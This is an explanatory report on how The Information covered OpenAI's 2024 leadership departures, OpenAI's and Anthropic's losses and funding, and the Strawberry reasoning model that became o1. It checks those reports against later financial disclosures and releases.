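# The Information's AI coverage in 2024: departures from OpenAI, company finances, Strawberry and the scaling slowdown

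## What is The Information, and how did it follow the departures from OpenAI?

The Information is a subscription news site in San Francisco that covers technology companies. Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded it in late 2013. In 2024 it published many of the year's inside reports on OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and on competitors such as Anthropic. Its reporters covered the departures of senior people from OpenAI, the company's losses, an unreleased model code-named Strawberry, and signs that larger models were bringing smaller improvements. Most of these stories relied on unnamed sources, and most of the text was behind a paywall.

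Departures are the easiest of these subjects to check, since people who leave a company usually say so or turn up somewhere else. Their reasons for leaving are harder to establish, and the reporting on them was much thinner.

### The outlet and its sources

Lessin wanted to leave routine company news to other sites and charge a high price for exclusive stories and longer analysis. According to *Inside (The) Information*, a 2016 profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, a subscription cost $399 a year and the site had ten full-time reporters. Observers estimated that it had around 10,000 members at the time, and ten of the eleven most highly valued tech companies subscribed. Lessin had started the business with family money and still owned all of it.

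The profile also reported a common complaint that Lessin is too close to the people the site covers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was a groomsman at her wedding, and executives who appear in the stories also pay to read them. Lessin replied that soft coverage would be bad for business because subscribers know what is true. Her argument seems right for a story about who has left OpenAI, which hundreds of people inside the company could check the same day, but it is less reassuring for stories about motives, because sources may favor one side.

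A small group wrote most of the personnel stories. Amir Efrati, the executive editor, joined from The Wall Street Journal in the site's early years. Stephanie Palazzolo, a former technology banker at Morgan Stanley, writes AI Agenda, which The Information describes as a daily AI newsletter. Jon Victor and Erin Woo co-wrote stories with them, and Aaron Holmes has written about Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer.

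These reporters usually describe a source by how much the person knows. The story on two firings in April 2024 cites "a person with knowledge of the situation", and the one on three exits that August cites "a person with direct knowledge of the moves". Each phrase refers to one person, without indicating whether that person works at OpenAI, used to work there or invests in it. One well-placed person may be enough to establish a resignation but is weak evidence of the reasons behind it.

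Readers without a subscription see only the headline, the byline and the first two or three paragraphs. They get the rest second hand, from news agencies and finance sites that summarize an exclusive in a few sentences, trade sites that rewrite it, and forum users who post summaries of the rewrites. In 2021 The Information was already boasting that major outlets had followed its stories "thousands of times". A retelling can include a detail from behind the paywall or leave out a hedge, and someone who reads only the retelling can't tell which has happened.

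### How companies build and run a language model

Some of the people who left OpenAI had led or worked on particular stages of its technical work. A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection, and after each batch of predictions the training software slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. The pretrained model has a great deal of knowledge but is not much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into a product by giving it examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training reinforces those that score well. Inference means running the finished model to answer users, and every reply uses some of the company's computing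 power.

### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. On Friday, November 17, that board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had "not been completely candid" with its members. Greg Brockman, the president and a cofounder, quit in response. Citing several people, The Information reported that three senior researchers had told associates they were resigning too: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating AI risks; and Szymon Sidor. Victor and Efrati saw this as a sign of old divisions at the company over safety. By Monday, according to The Information's count, more than 710 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter telling the board to resign and bring Altman back. Fortune (2024) recounted that the board reinstated him after five days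 and several directors stepped down.

Accounts differed on why Altman was fired. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, chief scientist and board member, had helped organize the firing. *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* (Moon, 2024) cites a report by The Information at the time that Sutskever thought the company was moving too quickly and not putting safety first. *Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) cites a New York Times report that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had written Altman a private memo questioning his management and had taken the same concerns to the board.

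The new board hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, but nothing that required his removal. Altman took back his board seat in March 2024. A month later, The Information wrote that the investigation had "exonerated" Altman, which goes further than the finding Fortune describes.

Sutskever lost his board seat but stayed at the company, largely out of sight. Pachocki came back and reportedly took over much of Sutskever's work. After that, any senior departure was going to raise suspicions of retaliation.

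### What the org charts record

Companies seldom publish org charts, which show who reports to whom, so The Information draws them itself and sells access through a more expensive subscription called Pro. Its *Org Charts* page advertises reporting lines for 3,000 executives and directors at nearly 70 companies, with new companies added every month.

Lessin explained the method around the site's fifth anniversary, when an updated version of the org charts went on sale. Her reporters phone people instead of scraping websites or crowdsourcing, which she called faster but "error-prone" in The Information. Sometimes they see a company's own chart. In April 2024, reporters viewed Tesla's and counted at least 35 people reporting directly to Elon Musk. One subscriber used a chart to plan a pitch to a potential client, and another was trying to poach a competitor's staff. The work presumably helps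 the newsroom too, because a reporter who has mapped a leadership team knows whom to call when one of its members leaves.

The Information published its chart of OpenAI in 2023, showing 24 key decision-makers, with an article by Victor. Current and former employees credited much of the company's success to a flat structure, with relatively few managers over the technical teams. Altman told the site that he could go and live on a beach and OpenAI would be fine. If key technical people did the same, he said, "we'll be in very bad shape". By the end of September 2024 the company had lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and its chief research officer.

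The charts are best at showing where people came from, since that takes only their names and previous jobs. In July 2024 Theo Wayt used an updated Amazon chart to show that one of the company's most ambitious AI divisions consisted almost entirely of people moved from the Alexa voice assistant team, plus several dozen recent hires from a startup called Adept. The charts are less good at showing who has power. The article that accompanied the Anthropic chart in December 2023 opened with the company's unusual governance, under which a separate body controls some of the board seats, and a diagram of managers and staff wouldn't show that. Someone's position on a chart also doesn't establish how much they matter. In its July 2026 version of the OpenAI chart, The Information warns that some key players are not immediately at the top, and gives the example of Brockman, a cofounder who reports to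 Altman and spends most of his time writing code. Nor can a chart show why someone no longer appears on it.

The Information published no org chart article about OpenAI in 2024. The late-2024 entries in its index cover companies such as Airbnb, Brex, Klarna and Notion, and the last OpenAI item before 2024 is about the staff letter. The OpenAI chart itself is on a separate page that the staff revise in place, and the page shows only the date of the latest revision. That date was November 26, 2025 in one version, then March 26 and July 16, 2026 in later ones. The staff may have revised the chart in 2024 without announcing it, but the dates on the page neither confirm this nor rule it out. Readers who wanted to follow the changes at the top of OpenAI that year had to rely on the news stories and Palazzolo's newsletter.

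### April: two firings

In an April 2024 exclusive, Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 under Sutskever and Jan Leike to study how to control AI far more capable than people. Pavel Izmailov worked on models that reason through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and had also spent time on the safety team.

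The Information reported little about the cause beyond the allegation of leaking, and wrote that it was "not clear" what the two had leaked. It noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, and that the departures were among the first staffing changes to surface since Altman returned to the board. Woo and Palazzolo did not allege a purge, though a reader could easily infer one from those details.

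Other outlets' retellings were less precise. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, described both men as safety researchers. Silicon UK included the useful detail that the firings followed an internal investigation. Gizmodo, also citing The Information, later wrote that the two had allegedly leaked "to journalists", but the opening paragraphs of The Information's article do not name a recipient.

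### May: Sutskever, Leike and the end of the Superalignment team

No publication reported the next two departures before they were announced. Sutskever announced his on X on Tuesday, May 14, and Leike followed within hours. In a warm message, Sutskever said he was leaving for a personally meaningful project and was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first wrote only that he had resigned.

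On Friday, Leike explained his resignation, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his statement that day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. In her next newsletter, Palazzolo summarized his complaint as the Superalignment team having too few resources and too little say over the company's work. The Information was summarizing a public statement and offered no separate account of the dispute. Altman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had more to do on safety, but didn't go into detail.

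There is better independent evidence for Leike's complaint about resources. When OpenAI set up the team, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it then had, for a problem it hoped to solve within four years. Fortune (2024) reported the following week that OpenAI had never fulfilled that commitment. Fortune's report supports the complaint more than anything The Information published that month.

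Accounts differ on who first reported the end of the team. Palazzolo's newsletter says The Information "first reported on Wednesday", which would be May 15, that OpenAI's research group had absorbed it. Two days later, Goldman and Kahn credited Bloomberg with the news that OpenAI had dissolved the team, while Quartz cited a confirmation that the company gave to Wired. These may not be quite the same news, since a team can move into a larger department and keep its name for a while, and OpenAI confirmed on Friday that this one no longer existed. The Information's report was earlier, though the outlets that followed the story credited others. According to Fortune, about 25 people remained on the team, and the company told them it was reassigning them.

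### August: three exits in one story

The Information's clearest personnel scoop of the year came on August 5, when Palazzolo, Victor and Efrati reported that Brockman was taking an extended leave, that John Schulman, another cofounder, had gone to Anthropic, and that Peter Deng, a product leader who had joined the year before, had also left. The Information called the moves "previously unreported" and cited one person as its source.

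Two of the three soon confirmed the news themselves. Brockman wrote on X that he was taking a sabbatical until the end of the year, his first chance to relax since cofounding the company. Schulman posted that he wanted to focus more on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and return to hands-on technical work. A second source for Deng's exit took longer to appear. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) credited The Information for that news the next day, and so did Business Insider in late September, when Deng's LinkedIn page still listed him at OpenAI.

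The Information wrote that the three moves "appear to be unrelated to one another", but in the same sentence took them as evidence that OpenAI's leadership had still not settled down after Altman's firing and return. Both can be true, since three people can leave for separate reasons and still find leaving easier because the company has been in turmoil for nine months.

Palazzolo also wrote a newsletter about who was replacing the people who had left, based on conversations with current and former employees and other insiders. The Information illustrated it with a photograph of Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in May.

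### September: Murati, McGrew and Zoph

News of the last big group of departures came from OpenAI itself. On September 25 Murati announced on X that she was leaving after six and a half years. According to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024), Altman then disclosed that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, were also leaving. However, according to an agency report in TechCentral's *Mira Murati is latest high-profile exit from OpenAI* (2024), all three announced their own departures. The Information covered the news the next day and gave Zoph's role more precisely, as head of post-training.

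Altman said the three had decided independently and amicably, though he admitted that the timing was abrupt. Palazzolo and Kalley Huang led their newsletter for The Information with the awkward timing. OpenAI was raising billions of dollars, and they wondered whether the investors had known the departures were coming. Fortune connected the exits to staff tensions that had persisted since the board crisis, and Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled Murati's part in that crisis and noted that OpenAI was planning to become a for-profit company. None of this reporting shows that these factors made Murati leave. ABC News' *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* reported that she spoke well of both Altman and the company in her parting note.

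### Was OpenAI driving out its safety staff?

Many people read the year's departures this way. In May, Hetzner (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that the exits raised the question of whether the safety team was "gradually being hollowed out". His list included Aschenbrenner, Sutskever, Leike, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had said he resigned in protest after losing confidence in the company. Kokotajlo's account, Leike's statement and the missing computing power are good evidence that some safety researchers left because of how OpenAI treated their work. They are weaker evidence that the company pushed them out, because Aschenbrenner is the only one of the five whom OpenAI is reported to have fired, and the rest of the Superalignment team got other jobs in the company.

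The August exits fit the pattern badly. Deng ran products. Brockman had sided with Altman in 2023, and he later came back. Schulman comes closest, because he left to work on alignment at the same rival that had already hired Leike. But in a post quoted by Data Center Dynamics, he wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", and that the leadership had been very committed to it. People tend to be polite when they leave, so his statement should be discounted somewhat. Still, Leike had shown three months earlier that a senior researcher could leave and say publicly what was wrong, and Schulman said the opposite. Given what the three did and said afterwards, The Information's description of the exits as "unrelated" holds up fairly well.

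Sherwood News had a data firm check how many of the 702 people named on a published version of the November 2023 staff letter had since changed employers. By September 2024 only 41 had, or about 6%. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because the firm relied on public sources such as LinkedIn, where Deng still appeared as an OpenAI employee weeks after The Information had reported his departure. Even with a low rate across the company, a handful of those 41 departures would have been a serious loss for a group as small as the Superalignment team.

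## How accurate were its figures on OpenAI's losses, the October funding round and Anthropic's growth?

OpenAI was private in 2024 and published no accounts, so reports about its finances were much harder to check than reports of a resignation. In 2023, The Information had reported that the company's losses roughly doubled in 2022 to about $540 million, citing three people with knowledge of its finances. On July 24, 2024, Efrati and Holmes published a figure about nine times as large in *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year*. They presented it as The Information's own analysis, based on internal financial data and on people involved in the business. "If we're right," they wrote, OpenAI would need to raise more cash within about a year.

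### How the reporters reached $5 billion

Only the total appears above the paywall, and the outlets that reported the calculation behind it disagree on some details. The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave the fullest breakdown in *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*.

Inference was the largest cost, at nearly $4 billion, a figure that came from a person familiar with the Microsoft servers OpenAI used for it. Microsoft charged about $10.30 an hour for a server with eight graphics processors, the chips that run the models, while its public prices ranged from $13.64 to $27.20. At the discounted price, $4 billion would rent about 44,000 such servers around the clock for a year. At the lowest public price, they would have cost about $5.3 billion, so a reporter who didn't know about the discount could easily have been wrong by more than $1 billion.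 However, the estimate was already a few months old, since it reflected the rate of spending as of March, according to Krietzberg in *OpenAI is on track to lose $5 billion this year*.

The Batch attributed the training figure, as much as $3 billion including payments for data, to a person with knowledge of the costs. Krietzberg wrote that a source said OpenAI had planned to spend $800 million on training but sped up the work and "ended up spending considerably more", and that The Information itself then estimated the total could reach $3 billion. Krietzberg's account is more likely to be right, because it explains where the number came from. If so, most of the training figure was a projection.

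The estimate of OpenAI's staff costs was even less certain. The Batch reported that The Information "guesstimates" them at $1.5 billion, including equity pay, based on a source at OpenAI and the company's job listings. OpenAI had projected spending $500 million on its workforce in 2023, when it doubled its headcount to 800. By July 2024 it had about 1,500 employees and nearly 200 open positions. The estimate works out to about $1 million per employee.

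These three items add up to $8.5 billion. Sources supplied figures for the $4 billion of inference and the original $800 million training budget. The other $3.7 billion was at least partly the reporters' own projection.

The Information based its revenue estimate on OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was $3.4 billion in June. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so OpenAI had taken in about $283 million that month. For a fast-growing company, this figure is higher than revenue over the past year and can be lower than revenue over the next. The Information expected revenue of $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion for all of 2024, depending on sales in the second half. Subtracting that from $8.5 billion of costs leaves a loss of $4 billion to $5 billion, and the headline used the upper end.

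### How other outlets changed the estimate

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations* correctly reported that training and inference together could cost $7 billion. At Cointelegraph, Alex O'Donnell wrote that OpenAI would spend about $7 billion "on AI training alone". That more than doubled the training estimate and left out inference, the cost of answering users, which made up more than half of the $7 billion. A reader of that version would wrongly conclude that OpenAI could stop losing money by training fewer models.

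The original report said that OpenAI, last valued at $80 billion, would have to go back to investors within a year or so, which is normal for a fast-growing startup. O'Donnell turned this into a risk of running out of cash within twelve months. The gaming site Dexerto ran the headline *OpenAI on verge of bankruptcy & heading for $5 billion in losses*, though it conceded in the article that bankruptcy was unlikely. Dexerto also repeated the $7 billion training figure and added another firm's estimate that ChatGPT's hardware cost $694,444 a day to run. That is about $250 million a year, a small fraction of the inference bill in the report Dexerto was summarizing.

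### What OpenAI's documents and accounts showed

The first good test came two months later, when The New York Times obtained documents that OpenAI had shown to potential investors. CNBC separately confirmed the main forecasts. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024). It expected ChatGPT to bring in $2.7 billion of that revenue, well above the $2 billion in The Batch's summary of The Information's report.

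The Information's July estimate matched OpenAI's own figure for its expected loss, $5 billion, but it was too low. The estimate included equity pay, whereas OpenAI's figure left it out. With equity pay included, OpenAI's expected loss would have been more than $5 billion.

Much better figures emerged in 2026, when the blogger Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the Financial Times independently verified them. The 2024 figures in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* confirm the revenue of $3.7 billion, but costs were $12.48 billion, almost $4 billion more than The Information had estimated.

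| OpenAI in 2024 | The Information, July 2024 | Investor documents, September 2024 | Audited accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.5–4.5 billion | $3.7 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Costs | $8.5 billion | About $8.7 billion, before equity pay (implied) | $12.48 billion |
| Loss | $4–5 billion | $5 billion, before equity pay | $8.78 billion from operations |

Efrati and Holmes were estimating OpenAI's costs minus its revenue, and the audited figure for that is $8.78 billion. The accounts also contain a loss of $5.09 billion, but that figure doesn't show that The Information was right. OpenAI's full net loss was $8.84 billion, and the company assigned $3.74 billion of it to "noncontrolling members capital", which left $5.09 billion attributable to OpenAI itself. Zitron found it unclear what this adjustment meant. In ordinary accounting, a parent company that doesn't own all of a subsidiary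 reports the subsidiary's whole loss and then assigns part of it to the other owners, which doesn't reduce the total loss.

It is harder to tell which of their cost items were wrong, because the accounts divide spending differently. Cost of revenue, which TechSpot connects with inference, was $2.65 billion, compared with the $4 billion estimate. But OpenAI may have recorded some inference elsewhere. In 2025, for example, it booked $527 million of Microsoft's charges under sales and marketing. Research and development came to $7.81 billion, compared with $3 billion for training in the July estimate, but research and development would normally include researchers' pay as well as computing. Sales, marketing and administration added $2 billion, and the July estimate had no line for them apart from salaries. Equity pay probably explains some of the remaining gap.

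The report was right about the scale of the problem and close on revenue, but it underestimated costs by about a third. Many readers would have suspected such a dramatic headline of exaggerating them instead.

People drew different conclusions from the estimate at the time. Krietzberg thought it added credence to the idea of an AI bubble, while The Batch pointed to the falling cost of inference and wouldn't bet against OpenAI. The accounts partly support both views. Cost of revenue fell from 72% of revenue in 2024 to 57% in 2025, but the operating loss grew from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion, mostly because research and development spending more than doubled.

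### The October funding round

OpenAI did go back to investors about ten weeks after the July article. Ma reported in late September that it was seeking $7 billion at a valuation of up to $150 billion, nearly twice its earlier valuation of $80 billion. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Tiger Global and the Emirati investment company MGX were in talks to join. Murati resigned a week before the round closed, but OpenAI had just released Strawberry as o1 and could show investors a new kind of model.

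On October 2, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was among the new investors. According to documents that The New York Times reviewed, the investment would become debt if OpenAI did not turn itself into a for-profit business within two years. OpenAI completed the conversion in 2025.

Other outlets broke much of this story. The Times had the investor documents, The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had dropped out of the talks, and Bloomberg reported that Altman might receive a 7% stake. OpenAI denied the report about the stake, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had discussed equity for Altman but had not settled on a figure. The Information had anticipated in July that OpenAI would need more money, but this was a modest success because a company with OpenAI's costs was likely to raise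 more anyway.

The Information's more distinctive reporting came a week after the round closed, when it calculated from OpenAI's financial documents that the company's annual loss could reach $14 billion in 2026, roughly three times the loss expected for 2024. That projection left out equity pay, so it can't be compared directly with the audited accounts. Even so, an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 suggests that OpenAI's costs ran well ahead of its plans. Revenue also exceeded its plans, though by much less. OpenAI had told investors to expect $11.6 billion in 2025, and it took in $13.07 billion.

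### Anthropic's revenue and cash burn

According to The Decoder, the July article also cited a person familiar with Anthropic's figures, who said the company expected to spend more than $2.7 billion in 2024, including $2.5 billion on computing. Anthropic also expected its annualized revenue to reach about $800 million by the end of the year, or $67 million a month, some of which it would have to share with Amazon. The Information put Anthropic's revenue at between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's.

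Dexerto and O'Donnell described the $2.7 billion as Anthropic's "burn rate" instead of its spending. Cash burn is the cash leaving a company minus the cash coming in, so it would be lower than total spending. Many readers compared the figure with OpenAI's $5 billion loss, but that comparison is invalid whether the $2.7 billion was burn or spending.

A company's loss can differ greatly from the cash it burns. Paying employees in shares creates an expense but uses no cash, while paying for next year's computing in advance uses cash before the expense is recorded. Changes in the value of a company's financing can also produce enormous losses on paper. Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public in the United States, contains an extreme example. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first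 half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that can convert into shares, and the notes rose in value with the company. In the same six months, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

The S-1 makes it possible to check most of the 2024 figures. Anthropic's revenue that year was $386 million, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). That is about a tenth of OpenAI's, at the bottom of the range The Information gave. The $800 million projection was for annualized revenue at the end of the year, and Anthropic beat it. The investment firm InterCapital puts its annualized revenue at roughly $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion by December. Anyone who took the $800 million for a year's sales, or for what Anthropic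 was already earning in July, would have badly overestimated the size of the business.

The Information's estimate that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on computing in 2024 closely matches later reporting. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024.

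The $2.7 billion forecast is harder to assess because it is unclear whether it referred to total spending or cash burn. Anthropic's 2024 operating loss of $2.98 billion, added to its revenue, implies operating expenses of about $3.4 billion, so a forecast of total spending would have been about a fifth too low. A forecast of cash burn may have been close or even too high, because an operating loss can differ from the cash used. In the first half of 2025, for instance, Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion, but its operations used only $1.5 billion in cash. The net loss is not a reliable guide to cash burn either. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the $42 billion net loss for 2025 was more than five times the one for 2024, so the 2024 net loss could have been as high as $8 billion, far more than that year's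 operating loss.

The Decoder judged in 2024 that Anthropic's position looked worse than OpenAI's, though on a smaller scale. Later figures support this for 2024, when Anthropic lost almost $8 on its operations for every dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost about $2.40. But the judgment was a poor predictor of later results. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026 and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, with an operating loss of $567 million.

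## What did it report about Strawberry before OpenAI released o1?

While OpenAI was looking for new investors in the summer of 2024, its researchers were preparing a reasoning model, which works in steps before it answers. Reporters had been following the work since the week of the board crisis, first under the name Q* (pronounced "Q Star") and later as Strawberry. Reuters and The Information each broke part of the story, and some later coverage got the credit wrong.

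### From Q* to Strawberry

The Information and Reuters both published on the night of November 22, 2023, a day after OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back. According to The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), both described a model that could solve simple math problems and that researchers thought could be a step toward AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) also cited sources who said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity, and that the letter was one factor in Altman's firing. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what the model could do.

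Other accounts have cast doubt on the story about the letter. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that the company's research progress played no role in the firing. The law firm that later investigated found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, but the finding agrees with what The Verge's source said four months earlier.

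The following week, Palazzolo wrote in The Information that its own article was "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters'. She reported that Q* could solve math problems it hadn't seen before, which she considered a big deal. She also included the view of Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who thought people shouldn't get too worked up about it.

Reuters was the first to report the name Strawberry, on July 12, 2024, in *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'*. Citing an internal document and sources, Reuters said the project was formerly known as Q*. One source said it involved a specialized form of post-training. Another compared it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method from Stanford in which a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. OpenAI hoped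 that Strawberry models would eventually plan ahead and browse the web on their own to do research.

Readers learned more about the method from this than from the code names. A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum passed on a guess that Q* combined Q-learning, a way of learning which actions pay off, with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. OpenAI mentioned neither when it released the model. Others assumed that "Strawberry" was a joke about chatbots miscounting the letter r in the word. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a post that the team "just chose a random word" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

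On September 10, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's most advanced AI model Strawberry to launch earlier than planned* (2024) said that The Information had "first revealed" the project the month before. Reuters had reported Strawberry's existence more than six weeks earlier, in mid-July. The Information had not claimed to be first, and Palazzolo credited Reuters in her August 27 newsletter. Tangermann, at Futurism, correctly credited Q* to both outlets and Strawberry to Reuters. SiliconANGLE's article also wrongly called Strawberry one of the main reasons for Altman's firing, six months after OpenAI had published the investigators' finding to the contrary.

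The Information was less careful about credit once o1 was out. On September 16, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote, "We first reported about the breakthrough behind Strawberry 10 months ago." This is true of their own earliest report, but if they meant that they beat everyone else, they left out Reuters, which had published the same night as that report.

### The August and September reports

The Information published two articles on August 27. In the main one, Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati reported that researchers aimed to launch Strawberry as part of a chatbot, possibly ChatGPT, as soon as that fall, citing two people who had been involved in the effort. In the other, a newsletter, Palazzolo added that OpenAI had demonstrated the technology to American national security officials over the summer, citing one person with direct knowledge of the meetings. According to the newsletter's headline, OpenAI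 was using Strawberry to develop "Orion", its next large model.

Most of the technical detail was behind the paywall, but Soto (2024) posted a summary with long excerpts on the forum LessWrong the next day. According to those excerpts, OpenAI had a large version of Strawberry and was shrinking it for use in a chatbot through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. OpenAI was using the large version to produce synthetic data, or training text written by an AI model, for Orion. A slow and expensive model can work out correct solutions to many hard problems, and the next model can learn from them. This could ease the shortage of good human-written text and reduce the errors Orion would pick up in training.

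The Information reported on September 10 that OpenAI planned to release Strawberry within two weeks, citing two people who had tested the model. On the morning of September 12, it told subscribers to expect the release by the end of the week. Metz (2024) noted in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* that Bloomberg had also reported a possible release that week. OpenAI released the model later on September 12.

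### What o1 turned out to be

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model called o1 that was still in development, and o1-mini, which was smaller and 80% cheaper. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the company had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes while working on a problem. In training, the model learned to notice its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and switch approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI did not disclose how it scored the reasoning during training.

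The most important result was that the model's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time for each answer. OpenAI plotted accuracy against the computing power used for each on a logarithmic scale. The points rose fairly steadily, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power again. Until then, developers had improved their models mainly by making the pretraining larger. Now they could also improve an answer by using more computing power when a user asked the question.

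OpenAI's main example was the AIME, a 15-problem contest for the strongest high school mathematics students in the United States. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%.

Customers could not use the model that earned those scores. In the same technical post, OpenAI listed o1-preview at 44.6%, several times GPT-4o's score but far below o1's. The product announcement from OpenAI (2024) compared 13% for GPT-4o with 83% for "the reasoning model", without explaining that these figures matched the scores from 64 attempts. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have expected o1-preview to be almost twice as good at the contest as it was.

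On release day, Brown wrote that o1 thought for seconds but future versions might think for hours, days or weeks. *o1* (2024), a profile of the model on the site LifeArchitect, quotes Brown asking what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. By September 2026, Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, had accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI could solve major problems in their field.

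### Which claims were right?

The table covers the main claims that The Information made or that other outlets relayed from it.

| Claim | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solves math problems it hasn't seen | November 2023, August 2024 | Confirmed |
| A smaller version would go into ChatGPT | August 27 | Confirmed, but distillation unconfirmed |
| A larger version made synthetic data for Orion | August 27 | Unconfirmed |
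| OpenAI had shown it to US national security officials | August 27 | Unconfirmed |
| Release within two weeks | September 10 | Confirmed |
| Pauses 10 to 20 seconds before answering | September 10 | Roughly right |
| Text only at first | September 10 | Confirmed |
| A version in ChatGPT's free tier at launch | September 12 | Wrong |

The AIME result is the best evidence on unseen problems, because the LifeArchitect profile puts the end of o1's training data at October 2023, before the 2024 contest. The Information said "today's chatbots" could not reliably solve such problems, but the difference was a matter of degree. GPT-4o solved some of the contest problems, and o1-preview failed on more than half.

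The detail about the pause comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI to launch new logic-focused AI model "Strawberry" soon* and other retellings. Metz wrote on release day that the model paused for "a matter of seconds", which is consistent with this, but OpenAI gave no fixed range. The model takes longer because it is writing its chain of thought, although SiliconANGLE's phrase "deliberate delay" makes the pause sound like a timer.

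Singh wrote in *OpenAI plans to release 'Strawberry' for ChatGPT in two weeks, Information reports* that, according to The Information, the initial version would not handle images. At launch, o1-preview couldn't accept images or files. The free-tier claim was wrong because OpenAI at first gave the models only to paying users, though it said it planned to bring o1-mini to free users.

The report of a smaller version for ChatGPT is harder to confirm in full. o1-mini fits it, but OpenAI also put o1-preview into ChatGPT and did not say that it had distilled either model from a larger Strawberry. It also did not mention Orion or synthetic data in the two release posts. The Orion claim is plausible, since a company with a good reasoning model would have an obvious use for its solutions, but in Soto's excerpts it comes from only one person with knowledge of the situation.

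The claim that OpenAI demonstrated Strawberry to national security officials also relies on one person's account. McKay linked the demonstration to OpenAI's promise to give the government early access to new models in *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials*. When OpenAI released o1, it said it had given the US and UK AI Safety Institutes early access to a research version. That makes the report more believable but doesn't confirm it, because testing by those institutes is different from a demonstration to security officials.

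Some testers felt that slightly better answers did not justify the wait, according to The Decoder's account of the September report. OpenAI's own comparisons support that complaint for everyday use. In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. OpenAI also conceded that GPT-4o would be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term.

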